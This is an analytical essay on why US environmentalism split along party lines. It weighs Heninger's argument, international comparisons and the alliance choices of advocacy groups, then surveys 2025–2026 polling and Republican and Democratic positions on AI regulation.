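In an experiment that Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported in 2020, however, Americans supported climate plans more when the plans also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. Bundling could still do harm, because a plan can gain support overall while the gap between the parties widens. The experiment also varied the contents of a plan, whereas mission creep concerns the reputation of the groups behind it. A more direct test of mission creep would describe the same climate group to everyone, tell only half of them its position on immigration, and compare how Democrats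 and Republicans in each half rated its climate proposals.

Bundling may also result from the split. A group with many Republican members risks losing them if it endorses a Democratic cause, so its leaders have a reason to stay neutral. Once most of those members have left, the leaders have less to lose by taking a side, and their remaining members and allies may press them to do so.

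## Could the split have been avoided?

Environmental groups could probably have kept more Republicans on their side for longer, but there is little evidence that they could have prevented the split on climate change. The main argument that they could have prevented it comes from Jeffrey Heninger, who studied the history of environmentalism in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He wanted to know how people working on AI safety could keep their cause from becoming partisan.

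### Heninger's argument

*Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of Heninger's report, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Environmentalism is more partisan in the United States today than most other issues are, than it is in other countries, and than it was in the United States in the 1980s.
2. Broad causes, such as the general growth of partisanship or the Republican preference for small government, were also at work on those other issues or in those other times and places. They therefore can't explain the difference.
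3. The explanation must lie in the choices of particular people. Climate scientists and environmentalists allied with Democratic politicians and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave fossil-fuel companies an opening to ally with the Republicans.

The comparison with other issues is fairly well supported. In 2023 Gallup measured the party gap on 24 questions. The gap on whether to put the environment ahead of energy development tied for the widest with the gap on whether the government should ensure that everyone has health care. Some of Heninger's readers objected that he relies on polls about climate and energy, and that Americans agree more about protecting land and wildlife. Their objection limits his claim about environmentalism in general but hardly affects his claim about climate.

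The comparison with the 1980s is accurate for voters. In a long-running survey, 75% of both self-described conservatives and self-described liberals said in 1990 that the country spent too little on the environment, according to Reason (2017). But Congress was already dividing. By Skocpol's figures, the gap between the parties' environmental voting scores more than doubled during the 1980s.

Heninger also points out that Republicans already wanted lower taxes and less regulation under Ronald Reagan, who nonetheless supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. But that treaty was fairly cheap to obey because chemical companies were already developing substitutes for the banned substances, and the 1992 climate treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Republican support for these two treaties is therefore weak evidence of how the party would have treated an expensive climate policy.

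The 1990 law against acid rain was a harder test because it imposed real costs on power plants that burned coal. Congress still passed it by large majorities, and President George H. W. Bush signed it. So Republicans could accept a burden on the fossil-fuel industry, though replacing the industry's products would have been a much heavier one.

Even if both premises are true, Heninger's conclusion does not follow, because something other than environmentalists' alliances could have changed in the United States around 1990. Reason mentions one candidate, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Some researchers think American conservatives then replaced their "Red Scare" with a "Green Scare". The timing fits, but British conservatives lost the same enemy and did not turn against climate policy for decades. The end of the Cold War can't be a sufficient explanation either, though it may have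 mattered more in a country where anti-communism had done so much to unite the right.

### Were Republicans available as allies?

One critic reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference and would have rejected it. The critic accepted that polarization had occurred and found it somewhat plausible that Al Gore and Bill Clinton were partly to blame. But they complained that it discards the other explanations Heninger considers and then treats the remaining one as proven. The critic also found little evidence in the report that environmentalists could have won over Republicans in Congress, and none that they worked "exclusively" with Democrats.

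Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that finding interested Republicans "would not have been too difficult". He doesn't name any from the early 1990s, though he suggests John McCain and Arnold Schwarzenegger as partners for Gore's 2006 documentary.

His evidence about think tanks is better. The Marshall Institute published the first sceptical work on climate by a major conservative think tank in 1991. According to AI Impacts, it was still the only one that regularly promoted scepticism in 1995, and most of the others had no public position. Environmentalists therefore had several years to approach the others. But a think tank that had published nothing on climate was not necessarily open to persuasion, especially if it was libertarian.

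A former environmental lobbyist, responding to Heninger online, recalled building coalitions of Republicans and Democrats in Congress from about 1990 to 2001, and working closely with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. If that is right, it supports Heninger in that conservatives were available as allies, but undermines him in that at least some environmentalists did work with them and the parties divided anyway. The lobbyist said these coalitions were falling apart by 2001 because working with the other side had begun to threaten groups' reputations, fundraising and access to politicians, and also blamed conservative organisers who pressured others to conform. This is one person's memory, and the coalitions may have dealt mostly with issues other than climate.

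The examples of two Republicans suggest that allies were easier to win than to keep. During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but he dropped the promise within two months of taking office. In late 2007, Newt Gingrich was promoting a book on conservation and complaining that his party's only response to environmental policy was "no". The next year he published a book calling for more oil drilling.

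Heninger's case also depends on who counts as an environmentalist. The two failures he considers most damaging, the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol, were both the Clinton administration's work. If Gore belonged to the environmental movement, the movement made serious mistakes, but its part was smaller if he was only a politician it supported. The Sierra Club and other groups endorsed Clinton and Gore in 1992, but they did not write the tax or negotiate the treaty.

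The critic also suggests that without Gore, Republicans and Democrats might have kept agreeing on climate change because neither party was attempting anything ambitious. Gore came very close to winning the presidency in 2000, and his administration might have achieved more than years of careful cooperation. Heninger replies, in effect, that partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular and made laws harder to pass. That fairly describes what followed, but it doesn't settle whether allying with Gore was a bad decision when environmentalists made it.

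### A clash with the oil and coal industries

The critic suggests that the split was unavoidable because environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had opposing interests and were each strong enough to win over a major party. On this view, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that threatened the companies' profits. Oil, coal and manufacturing companies had already founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight such policies, and it spent tens of millions of dollars before it disbanded in 2001.

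This theory explains the timing well, but it explains less well why the companies' opposition set the parties against each other instead of dividing each one internally. Coal miners' unions had long been part of the Democratic coalition, and some Democrats from oil states supported the industry. The companies could have tried to stop climate policy through sympathetic members of both parties, as many industries do. Heninger thinks their move towards the Republicans was unsurprising, since Republicans were friendlier to business and oil-producing states leaned Republican. But that concession weakens his case, because environmentalists could not change which states produced oil.

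If this kind of clash always divides parties, it should have divided them in other rich countries with large energy industries. International surveys allow a rough test.

### How unusual is the United States?

*In Response to Climate Change, Citizens in Advanced Economies Are Willing To ...* (Bell, Poushter and colleagues, 2021) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people on the left and people on the right, not between supporters of particular parties.

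| Question | United States | Widest gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Would make some or a lot of changes to how they live and work | 49 | Canada, 26 |
| Are concerned that climate change will harm them personally | 59 | Australia, 41 |
| Think international climate action will mostly benefit their economy | 41 | Canada, 24 |
| Think their own country is handling climate change well | 41 | Australia, 50 |

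Heninger uses the first question, on which the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other country's. The American gap was also the widest on personal harm, but by a smaller margin, and Australia was more divided than the United States on the last question. Part of the American lead may come from the survey's design, since Americans answered online and called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative, while people elsewhere answered by phone and placed themselves on a left-right scale.

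Pew measured ideology in only 14 of the 17 places. On the first question, ten of the 14 had a significant left-right gap and four did not. Heninger counts seven places without a significant gap (Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore), but three of these apparently have no data on ideology. In all 14 places with data, people on the left were more concerned than people on the right about personal harm. Bell and colleagues add that in ten of the 14, majorities on the left, in the centre and on the right were all concerned. So some left-right difference on climate seems normal in rich countries, but not one as wide as in the United States.

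For another international comparison, psychologists surveyed 5,323 people online in 25 countries and territories in 2016. They measured how strongly five kinds of belief, including right-wing views, individualism and belief in conspiracy theories, correlated with doubt that humans cause climate change. All five links were strongest in the United States. The correlation between right-wing views and climate scepticism was 0.44 there, compared with 0.30 in Australia and an average of 0.09 across the 24 places outside the United States. Political views can therefore account for about 19% of the variation in scepticism in the United States and less than 1% in the average country.

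The results count against the idea that being conservative is enough to make people doubt climate science. But after the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, each country's sample had only about 160 people, too few to reliably distinguish the American figure from the Australian one.

The same study gives the critic some support. The link between right-wing views and scepticism was stronger in countries with higher carbon emissions per person, a rough measure of how much a country depends on fossil fuels. The United States, Canada and Australia all have high emissions per person. But emissions also reflect how people live, so the pattern could arise without lobbying by oil companies, because voters in these countries would have to give up more driving and heating.

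In response to the suggestion that Americans simply disagree about everything, Heninger points to South Korea and France, where people also report strong conflict between supporters of different parties. Across 14 countries, he found no correlation between such conflict and the left-right gap in views on changing one's way of life. With so few countries, though, he could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

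A French reader of Heninger's work offered a simpler explanation for France. In this reader's view, the mainstream French right is close to Joe Biden, so France has no large party with the Republicans' views on climate, guns or abortion. If so, French environmentalists never faced opponents like the Republicans, and clever alliances were not what kept conservatives on their side. Heninger replies that even the far-right leader Marine Le Pen has climate policies fairly similar to those of the centrist president, Emmanuel Macron. Both want mostly nuclear electricity. Conservatives may find it easier to accept a climate policy built on a large national industry they already like.

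### Britain's long agreement

Britain is a better comparison than France because its Conservatives, like the Republicans, moved towards smaller government and lower taxes in the 1980s. It was also a major oil producer in the 1990s and the home of BP. Yet Margaret Thatcher called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989, and her party supported climate policy for decades afterwards.

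In 2006 the British Conservative leader, David Cameron, joined the campaign group Friends of the Earth in calling for a climate law before the Labour government had agreed to introduce one. The Climate Change Act, which set legally binding targets for cutting emissions, passed its final vote in the House of Commons in 2008 by 463 to 3. In 2019 a Conservative government under Theresa May strengthened the target to net zero emissions by 2050.

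This is probably the best evidence for Heninger's view. An environmental group worked with the leader of the main right-wing party, and the two largest parties then competed to look greener. The example also counts against the critic's theory, since a powerful oil industry did not make a split unavoidable at the time.

But Britain's Conservatives had less to lose from climate policy. Their government had defeated the coal miners' union, an ally of Labour, in the 1984–85 strike, and the coal industry shrank quickly afterwards. By 2008 few Conservative politicians depended on people who worked in coal. Cameron was also trying to make his party look more modern after three election defeats, which gave him his own reason to accept an invitation from environmentalists.

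The agreement has since broken down. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars, and in October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She said that climate change was real but that the act had loaded the country with costs. May called the promise a catastrophic mistake. By then the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that opposed the net zero target and was leading in the polls.

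Heninger cited the British Conservatives as a party that still supported climate policy, but he wrote before Badenoch's promise. Their reversal suggests that good relations with both parties can delay a split without ruling one out. It came in 2025, after energy prices had risen sharply and while a rival party was offering voters a reason to blame climate policy. Friends of the Earth had not begun to neglect Conservatives that year.

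Even so, 17 years of agreement between the main parties is a long time. Governments of both parties kept the same law, and companies could plan around it. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, although the country had begun replacing coal with gas long before the act. If American environmentalists had delayed their own split by 17 years, from 1994 to 2011, it would have come after the Senate considered the climate bill.

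### The groups already inside each party

The political scientist David Karol's explanation depends less on individual politicians. He treats a party as a coalition of organised groups, such as unions, churches and industries. Politicians take positions that keep these groups in the coalition, so a party tends to adopt the views of the groups already in it. When a new group joins, the party's politicians move towards the group's position, often including those who used to oppose it.

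Applied to climate, this predicts that a Republican who favored climate action would be a weak ally if important Republican groups objected. Bush's broken promise on carbon dioxide and the omission of McCain's emissions cap from the 2008 Republican platform both fit the prediction. It also suggests why Britain was different, since coal workers there belonged to Labour's coalition rather than the Conservatives'.

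If Karol is right, even with a Republican equivalent of Gore, environmentalists would have needed an organised group inside the Republican coalition that wanted climate policy and could punish politicians who abandoned it. Hunters and anglers might have formed such a group, because their licence fees and equipment taxes pay for much of the states' wildlife conservation. But they had a direct interest in local land and water, and a much less obvious one in a carbon tax.

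Coalitions also change, which leaves some room for Heninger's view. The oil and gas industry still gave substantial sums to Democrats in the early 1990s, so when the split began it was less firmly part of the Republican coalition than it later became. Karol's theory also doesn't predict which group wins when two groups in the same party disagree. Coal miners and environmentalists both belonged to the Democratic coalition, and most of the party eventually sided with the environmentalists.

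### What advocates controlled

Environmental groups could have made it easier for Republicans to work with them by choosing differently which politicians and think tanks to approach, whom to endorse, and which other causes to support. They could also have refused to back a badly designed bill, though they might then have lost the trust of Democrats who were trying to help. Heninger's advice to other movements focuses on these choices.

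They could not choose Clinton's running mate, and they had little or no control over the 1994 election campaign, the location of oil and coal, or the cost of replacing those fuels. They had some influence over Gore after he took office because he needed their support, but he also had an administration to defend and an election of his own to win.

It is therefore fairer and more realistic to judge environmentalists by whether different choices would have kept the few Republican senators the climate bill needed in 2009 and 2010 than by whether the parties split. Environmental groups might have kept that many Republican allies even as most of the party turned against them, although Bush and Gingrich had shown that early sympathy did not guarantee a vote.

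## Which hiring and alliance practices slowed or hastened the split?

Environmental groups probably hastened the split by relying on Democratic politicians and endorsing fewer Republicans over time. Groups that worked with Republicans helped win a major law in 1990 and a few later votes, but they never kept many Republicans on their side for long. Most of the evidence shows only whether a practice came before or after the parties moved apart. No study isolates the effect of hiring, which groups control more fully than they control their allies.

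### Democratic champions

Al Gore became a more powerful ally for environmentalists as he rose from the House to the vice presidency, and they had little reason to look for another. Other early champions in Congress were also Democrats, including Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado, who said that supporters of energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue". He thought conservation was good policy even if the theory of warming was wrong. Conservatives who saw climate change as a pretext for regulation could quote him.

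The drawback of relying on Gore is clearest after 2006, when *An Inconvenient Truth* came out. The film hardly changed public opinion overall, but more Democrats became activists while Republicans grew more sceptical. This fits Merkley and Stecula's finding that Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democratic leaders appeared in the news. But Democratic and Republican voters had been moving apart since 1997 and might have continued without the film.

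By then environmentalists also had Republican partners. They supported John McCain's bills in the Senate, and Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced cap-and-trade in California as governor. Few Republicans in Congress followed either man. A Republican champion as prominent as Gore might have slowed the split, but the two men's experience gives little reason to think one would have stopped it.

### Endorsing one party

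The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), which scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, began taking sides in presidential elections before Gore was well known. According to Karol's *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018), in 1976 the LCV called the Democrat Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and the Republican Gerald Ford "hopeless", but endorsed neither. In 1980, alarmed by Ronald Reagan's candidacy, it endorsed Carter. The Sierra Club endorsed Walter Mondale in 1984, and both groups have supported every later Democratic nominee that Karol covers. These dates weaken Jeffrey Heninger's account, in which such groups mostly stayed out of party politics until Gore joined Bill Clinton's campaign in 1992.

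Endorsements for Congress stayed mixed for longer. According to a New York Times interview with Gene Karpinski, who led the LCV for almost two decades, about 20% of the candidates it endorsed for federal office were Republicans when he took over, and none were in 2024. The forum user hatrack (2025) excerpted the interview in *Former LCV Head*. Another group, Environment America, endorsed 45 House candidates in 2016, including four Republicans, none of whom faced a strong opponent.

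Karpinski blames the Republican Party, which he says the oil, gas and coal industries captured. A group that endorses politicians for their environmental votes will endorse fewer Republicans as Republicans cast fewer such votes, so the decline in Republican endorsements is partly a result of the split. The decline can also make the split worse, because a Republican who expects no endorsement however he votes has one less reason to risk angering his party. Karol's later book, *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), likewise argues that interest groups and parties change each other.

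Karol also compared senators from the same state but different parties. Their LCV scores were about as far apart as those of Democratic and Republican senators in general, so differences between states can't explain most of the gap. Pressure from allied groups and donors may explain part of it, although the two senators from each state also faced different primary voters.

Losing even a few Republican allies can matter. In 2005, 25 House Republicans withheld their votes from a budget bill until their leaders removed a provision allowing oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge. When the provision came back in 2017, only 12 House Republicans objected, and it became law.

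### Scientists, staff and spokespeople

American scientists' political donations now go almost entirely to Democrats. Federal records, which list donors' employers and occupations, show how much this has changed. The last two rows of the table, on environmental donors and renewable-energy companies, use figures from Karol.

| Donors | Earlier share of donations going to Republicans | Later share |
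|---|---|---|
| University and college employees | About 40% (1984–2000) | Under 10% (2021) |
| Energy companies' employees | 60% (1990–2000) | 30% (2020) |
| Energy companies' scientists and engineers | 50% (2008–2012) | 10% (2018–2020) |
| Environmental donors | 7% (2014) | 3% (2016) |
| Renewable-energy companies | 42% (2014) | 36% (2016) |

Professors' political donations are more one-sided than those of other university employees, with about 5% going to Republicans since 2016. But most scientists give nothing, and those who do probably care more about politics than their colleagues. Online fundraising has also brought in many new small donors, so recent years are hard to compare with earlier ones. Few of these scientists study the climate.

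The timing suggests that scientists' politics did not start the split. Members of Congress began to divide sharply on climate in 1994 and voters in 1997, while university employees' donations stayed about 40% Republican until 2000. The researchers who compiled these figures think scientists left the Republican Party because its leaders attacked their findings. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, trace those attacks to conservatives' hostility to regulation, which they say business leaders had encouraged for nearly a century.

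Scientists' move to the Democrats may still have made the split harder to reverse. The share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. In *Remember who the enemy is*, Pielke suggests that leading science communicators with extreme partisan views may be adding to polarization, and he criticises the climate science community for celebrating them. The experiments on party cues make his suggestion plausible, but any such effect is hard to separate from that of Republican politicians' attacks on scientists.

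There is better evidence that a Republican spokesperson can help. In a study published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested professionally made videos in which Republicans explained climate change in terms of conservative values. Republicans who saw the videos became more likely to accept that climate change was real, human-caused and harmful. But the study only tested who speaks in public, and a group could find Republican spokespeople without employing any Republicans.

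Comparable figures on the politics of environmental groups' staff do not seem to exist. The closest substitute is the share of environmental donors' 2016 political donations that went to Republicans, which was 3%. This suggests that groups recruiting from their own supporters would find few Republicans, but it doesn't show whether the groups turned conservatives away or few applied.

### Conservative think tanks

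Environmentalists had roughly five years to approach conservative think tanks before the think tanks' sceptical documents on climate became common in 1996 and 1997, as governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol. Some people did try, if the former lobbyist who responded to Heninger remembers correctly.

Jerry Taylor argued against climate policy for years at the libertarian Cato Institute, then came to support a carbon tax and founded the Niskanen Center, which published Karol's 2018 report. His example shows that someone committed to free markets could support climate policy. But he founded the center after most Republicans in Congress had taken a position, and few of them followed him. It is unclear whether he would have had more influence if he had changed his mind earlier.

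### Working with a Republican president, and with business

In 1989 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) helped President George H. W. Bush design a plan to reduce acid rain. EDF had proposed cap-and-trade for sulphur dioxide from power plants. Many other environmentalists disliked the idea because it seemed to sell a right to pollute. Congress put the plan into the Clean Air Act of 1990, which passed with more than 400 votes in the House.

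EDF deserves some of the credit, since it offered a Republican White House a method that conservatives could defend. But Bush had already promised to act on acid rain, Democrats controlled Congress, and coal plants could comply by installing scrubbers or burning cleaner coal. EDF's success also had little lasting effect on the Republican Party. McCain pointed to the acid-rain market when he proposed the same method for carbon dioxide in 2008, and most Republicans in Congress rejected it a year later.

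EDF next tried to reach Republicans through business. In January 2007 it joined three other environmental groups and ten large companies, including General Electric and Duke Energy, in the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). If corporations asked for a cap on emissions, Republicans might find it harder to call the cap bad for business. USCAP published a detailed plan in January 2009, and much of it went into that year's House climate bill.

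We can't tell how many of the eight House Republicans who supported the bill were influenced by USCAP. The partnership may have done more to reassure Democrats from industrial states. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left it in February 2010, five months before Senate leaders gave up on the bill. Theda Skocpol argues that USCAP negotiated with executives in Washington but also needed organised supporters across the country. Her criticism is persuasive in the case of Republican senators, because they had more to fear from conservative primary voters than from companies like General Electric.

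### The House Climate Solutions Caucus

Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that wants a carbon tax, took the approach that Skocpol thought USCAP lacked. It recruits volunteers across the country, including conservatives, to talk to their own members of Congress. According to ThinkProgress, one volunteer approached Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat, about forming a bipartisan group. In February 2016, Deutch and Carlos Curbelo, a Florida Republican, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2023) says the lobby is proud of its part in the caucus's creation and growth.

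A caucus in this sense is an informal group of legislators with a shared interest and no formal power over bills. Members joined in pairs, one from each party, under the "Noah's Ark" rule. They had to say publicly that they were concerned about human-caused climate change, according to The New Republic, but they didn't need a record of voting for climate policy.

The caucus grew from 12 members in early 2017 to 90 by November 2018. The pairing rule encouraged this growth, because a Democrat who wanted to join had to find a willing Republican, and it gave Democrats little reason to be selective. Karol found that only one of the 36 Republicans who had joined by February 2018, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted with the LCV at least half the time. Their median score was 9 out of 100. Only three of the caucus's Republicans signed Curbelo and Deutch's letter asking President Trump to stay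 in the Paris agreement.

The main test came in July 2018, shortly before Curbelo introduced his carbon tax bill, when the House voted on the anti-carbon-tax resolution that Americans for Prosperity had promised to score. The resolution, which had no legal effect, passed 229 to 180. Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes. Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* reports that only four of the caucus's 43 Republicans voted against it. It would have failed if 25 of the others had also voted no.

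Steve Valk, the lobby's spokesman, said that a Republican who opposed the resolution could lose a good committee seat, because its sponsor was the third-ranking Republican in the House. Opponents of a carbon tax also publicised the dissenters' names. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes* listed the six Republicans who opposed the resolution as "voting for carbon taxes", though no tax was up for a vote.

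Citizens' Climate Lobby saw the result as progress. No Republican had opposed an identical resolution in 2016, and the margin had since fallen from 74 votes to 49. But two of the six Republicans who opposed the 2018 resolution were not caucus members at the time, so membership did not reliably predict how a Republican would vote. The caucus may have given a few sympathetic Republicans political cover, but it evidently did not change how most of its Republican members voted.

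In the November election, 13 of the caucus's 45 Republicans lost their seats, including Curbelo. Another seven were retiring and one had lost a primary, according to InsideSources, so only 24 remained. No Democratic member lost. Twelve of the 36 members Karol studied came from districts that Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, where any Republican was vulnerable that year, so the losses don't show that Republicans were defeated for supporting climate policy. Valk thought Fitzpatrick's climate message may even have helped him win.

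Environmental groups had disagreed about whether to support Curbelo. Roll Call's *Midterms Wash Away Nearly Half of Climate Caucus Republicans* (2018) reports that EDF's political arm supported him, while the Sierra Club endorsed the Democrat who beat him. The Sierra Club wanted more than speeches and had accused some of the caucus's Republicans of joining to improve their chances in competitive districts. Carbon Tax Center (2018), which shared Curbelo's basic aim, considered a Democratic majority more valuable than token Republican bills.

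The Sierra Club's choice was reasonable for that election, since the majority party decides which bills the House votes on. But the Democrats gained about 40 seats and needed only 23, so they would have won the House without Curbelo's. Other Republicans could see that sponsoring a carbon tax had not earned him the Sierra Club's support. That may have discouraged them from sponsoring one, although nobody has measured whether it did.

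The caucus survived, but E&E News describes it as "largely stagnant" in the following years. In July 2023 its leaders announced that it had equal numbers from each party for the first time in more than four years (House Climate Solutions Caucus, 2023). Two years later Republicans repealed much of the Democrats' support for clean energy. The bill passed the House 218 to 214 and would have failed if two of its Republican supporters had voted no. Andrew Garbarino, the caucus's Republican co-chair, said he was satisfied because the bill was not the full repeal that many colleagues had demanded, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters. The caucus's Republicans may have helped to save some of the tax credits, but the caucus did not stop the bill.

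### Heninger's advice

Heninger's most important advice to other movements is to form alliances with people and institutions in both parties from the start. He recommends recruiting or persuading Democratic and Republican congressional staff, and analysts at liberal and conservative think tanks. He thinks personal relationships often matter more than whether a policy follows from someone's ideology.

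Heninger's reasoning is plausible. Congressional staff help draft bills and choose witnesses for hearings, so a Republican committee aide who knew climate scientists in 1995 might have invited more of them. But the committee's chair could have overruled the aide. Researchers could compare members' votes before and after those members hired someone from an environmental group, but members who make such a hire are probably sympathetic already. Heninger also warns against drawing too much from the history of one movement.

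He also advises activists not to give up on one party once a divide appears. He thinks some environmentalists probably decided around 2000 that the issue was already partisan, and that working with only one side could therefore do no further harm. The partisan gap on Gallup's question about whether warming had begun was about 11 points then and is 54 now. Greater effort might not have prevented that growth, but a divide can still get much worse after people start to consider it settled.

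Some people kept trying to win Republican support for climate policy. ClearPath, founded by the North Carolina businessman Jay Faison, supports Republicans who favour nuclear power, carbon capture and other clean technology. In 2017 the former Republican cabinet members James Baker and Henry Paulson proposed a carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public, but the Trump administration did not adopt it. Bob Inglis's 2010 primary defeat probably discouraged other Republicans from joining such efforts, although Karol notes that Inglis had also angered conservatives by opposing the 2007 troop surge in Iraq.

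Much later, the Sierra Club also tried to win back conservatives. In WNYC Studios' *Talking to Conservatives About Climate Change*, the journalist David Remnick describes its outreach to Republican states under Ben Jealous, who became director in 2023. By then, the club had endorsed Democrats for president for almost 40 years, so conservatives had good reason to doubt that it was neutral.

Heninger also suggests working on local problems, where national party positions are less clear and unusual alliances form more easily. Karpinski similarly says that the LCV's state affiliates get more bipartisan support. But this may not carry over to Congress. According to an article published by LSE (2024), the parties had moved apart in every region and on subjects from air quality to public land, which many people experience as local concerns.

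## Where do the two parties stand on AI now?

Most voters in both parties want the government to do more to regulate AI, though a larger share of Democrats do. The parties' leaders are further apart. President Trump opposes binding limits on AI development, while the Democrats who will control Congress from January 2027 want to pass some. But each party is divided over AI, and rival donors funded campaigns in both parties during the 2026 midterms.

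### How worried are voters?

Until recently, Republicans were the more worried party. Pew Research Center asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said they were more concerned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that by June 2025 the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Democratic share had risen 20 points since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026. That is close to the previous year's total, though the parties may have moved apart since June 2025.

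Other pollsters ask about regulation, the pace of AI development and data centres (buildings full of computers that train and run AI models). The table's earliest figures come from Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts. The 2026 figures come from Fox News (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The table also includes an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* and an NBC exit poll cited by MeriTalk, a technology news site.

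| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025, national sample | Agree that the government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| Same poll | Believe AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
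| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Same poll | Oppose the construction of new data centres "in your area" | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Program for Public Consultation, published July 2026, national sample | Favour a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026, adults | AI is developing "too fast" | About three-quarters | About half | About 25 points |
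| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Same poll | Oppose building more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% | 32 points |
| NBC exit poll in MeriTalk, November 2026, voters | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 65% | 39% | 26 points |

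The parties are close on whether to protect the public and whether to create a regulator, but further apart on whether the government has done enough and whether AI is developing too fast. Part of this difference may reflect who is in power, because a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising a Republican president and Congress. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union to do so. Even so, most Republicans told Annenberg in the summer of 2026 that the government had done too little.

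Some of the evidence that the parties agree is weaker than it looks. Eichen and colleagues describe Democrats and Republicans as "of one mind" on regulation despite a 12-point gap, partly because party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, age and other traits. But party and ideology overlap so much that controlling for one removes much of the effect of the other. The Program for Public Consultation mostly tests policies that earlier surveys found popular in both parties, so its results don't measure how often the parties agree about AI in general.

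About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, and less on the environment. Fox News found a sharper split over whether to work with other countries on AI rules. About 60% of Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with them, while about 60% of Republicans wanted it to act independently.

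Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on it, and only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would handle it better. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of voters in an April 2026 poll thought the Democrats would do better on AI and 46% thought the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

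Annenberg's survey is the most useful for following change because nearly all the same people answered it in the spring and summer of 2026. The party gap on whether the government had done too little moved from 24 points to 22, well within the margin of error. In the December 2025 poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI was 7 points higher than two years earlier, and 10 points higher among Democrats.

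The exit poll suggests that the two parties' voters now also differ in how important they consider AI. But the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so some respondents may have been thinking about electricity bills.

### Trump, the states and Republican critics

The clearest vote in Congress so far came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. It would have denied certain federal money to states that regulated AI. Its Republican opponents included Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who helped defeat it, and 17 governors.

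The parties agreed less than the vote suggests, because Republican leaders kept trying to pass a similar measure. By March 2026 they had twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Senators could also oppose the ban for different reasons, such as protecting children or defending states' right to make their own laws, without supporting any particular federal rule.

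Trump has also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs judges or Congress to override it.

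In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, and local authorities could decide where data centres go. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the plan. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn was more guarded, calling it a roadmap.

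Voters show little sign of a party split over which level of government should lead on AI regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, and 15% in each party preferred the states. A third of all adults were unsure. People who prefer federal rules may still object to losing state rules before Congress passes replacements.

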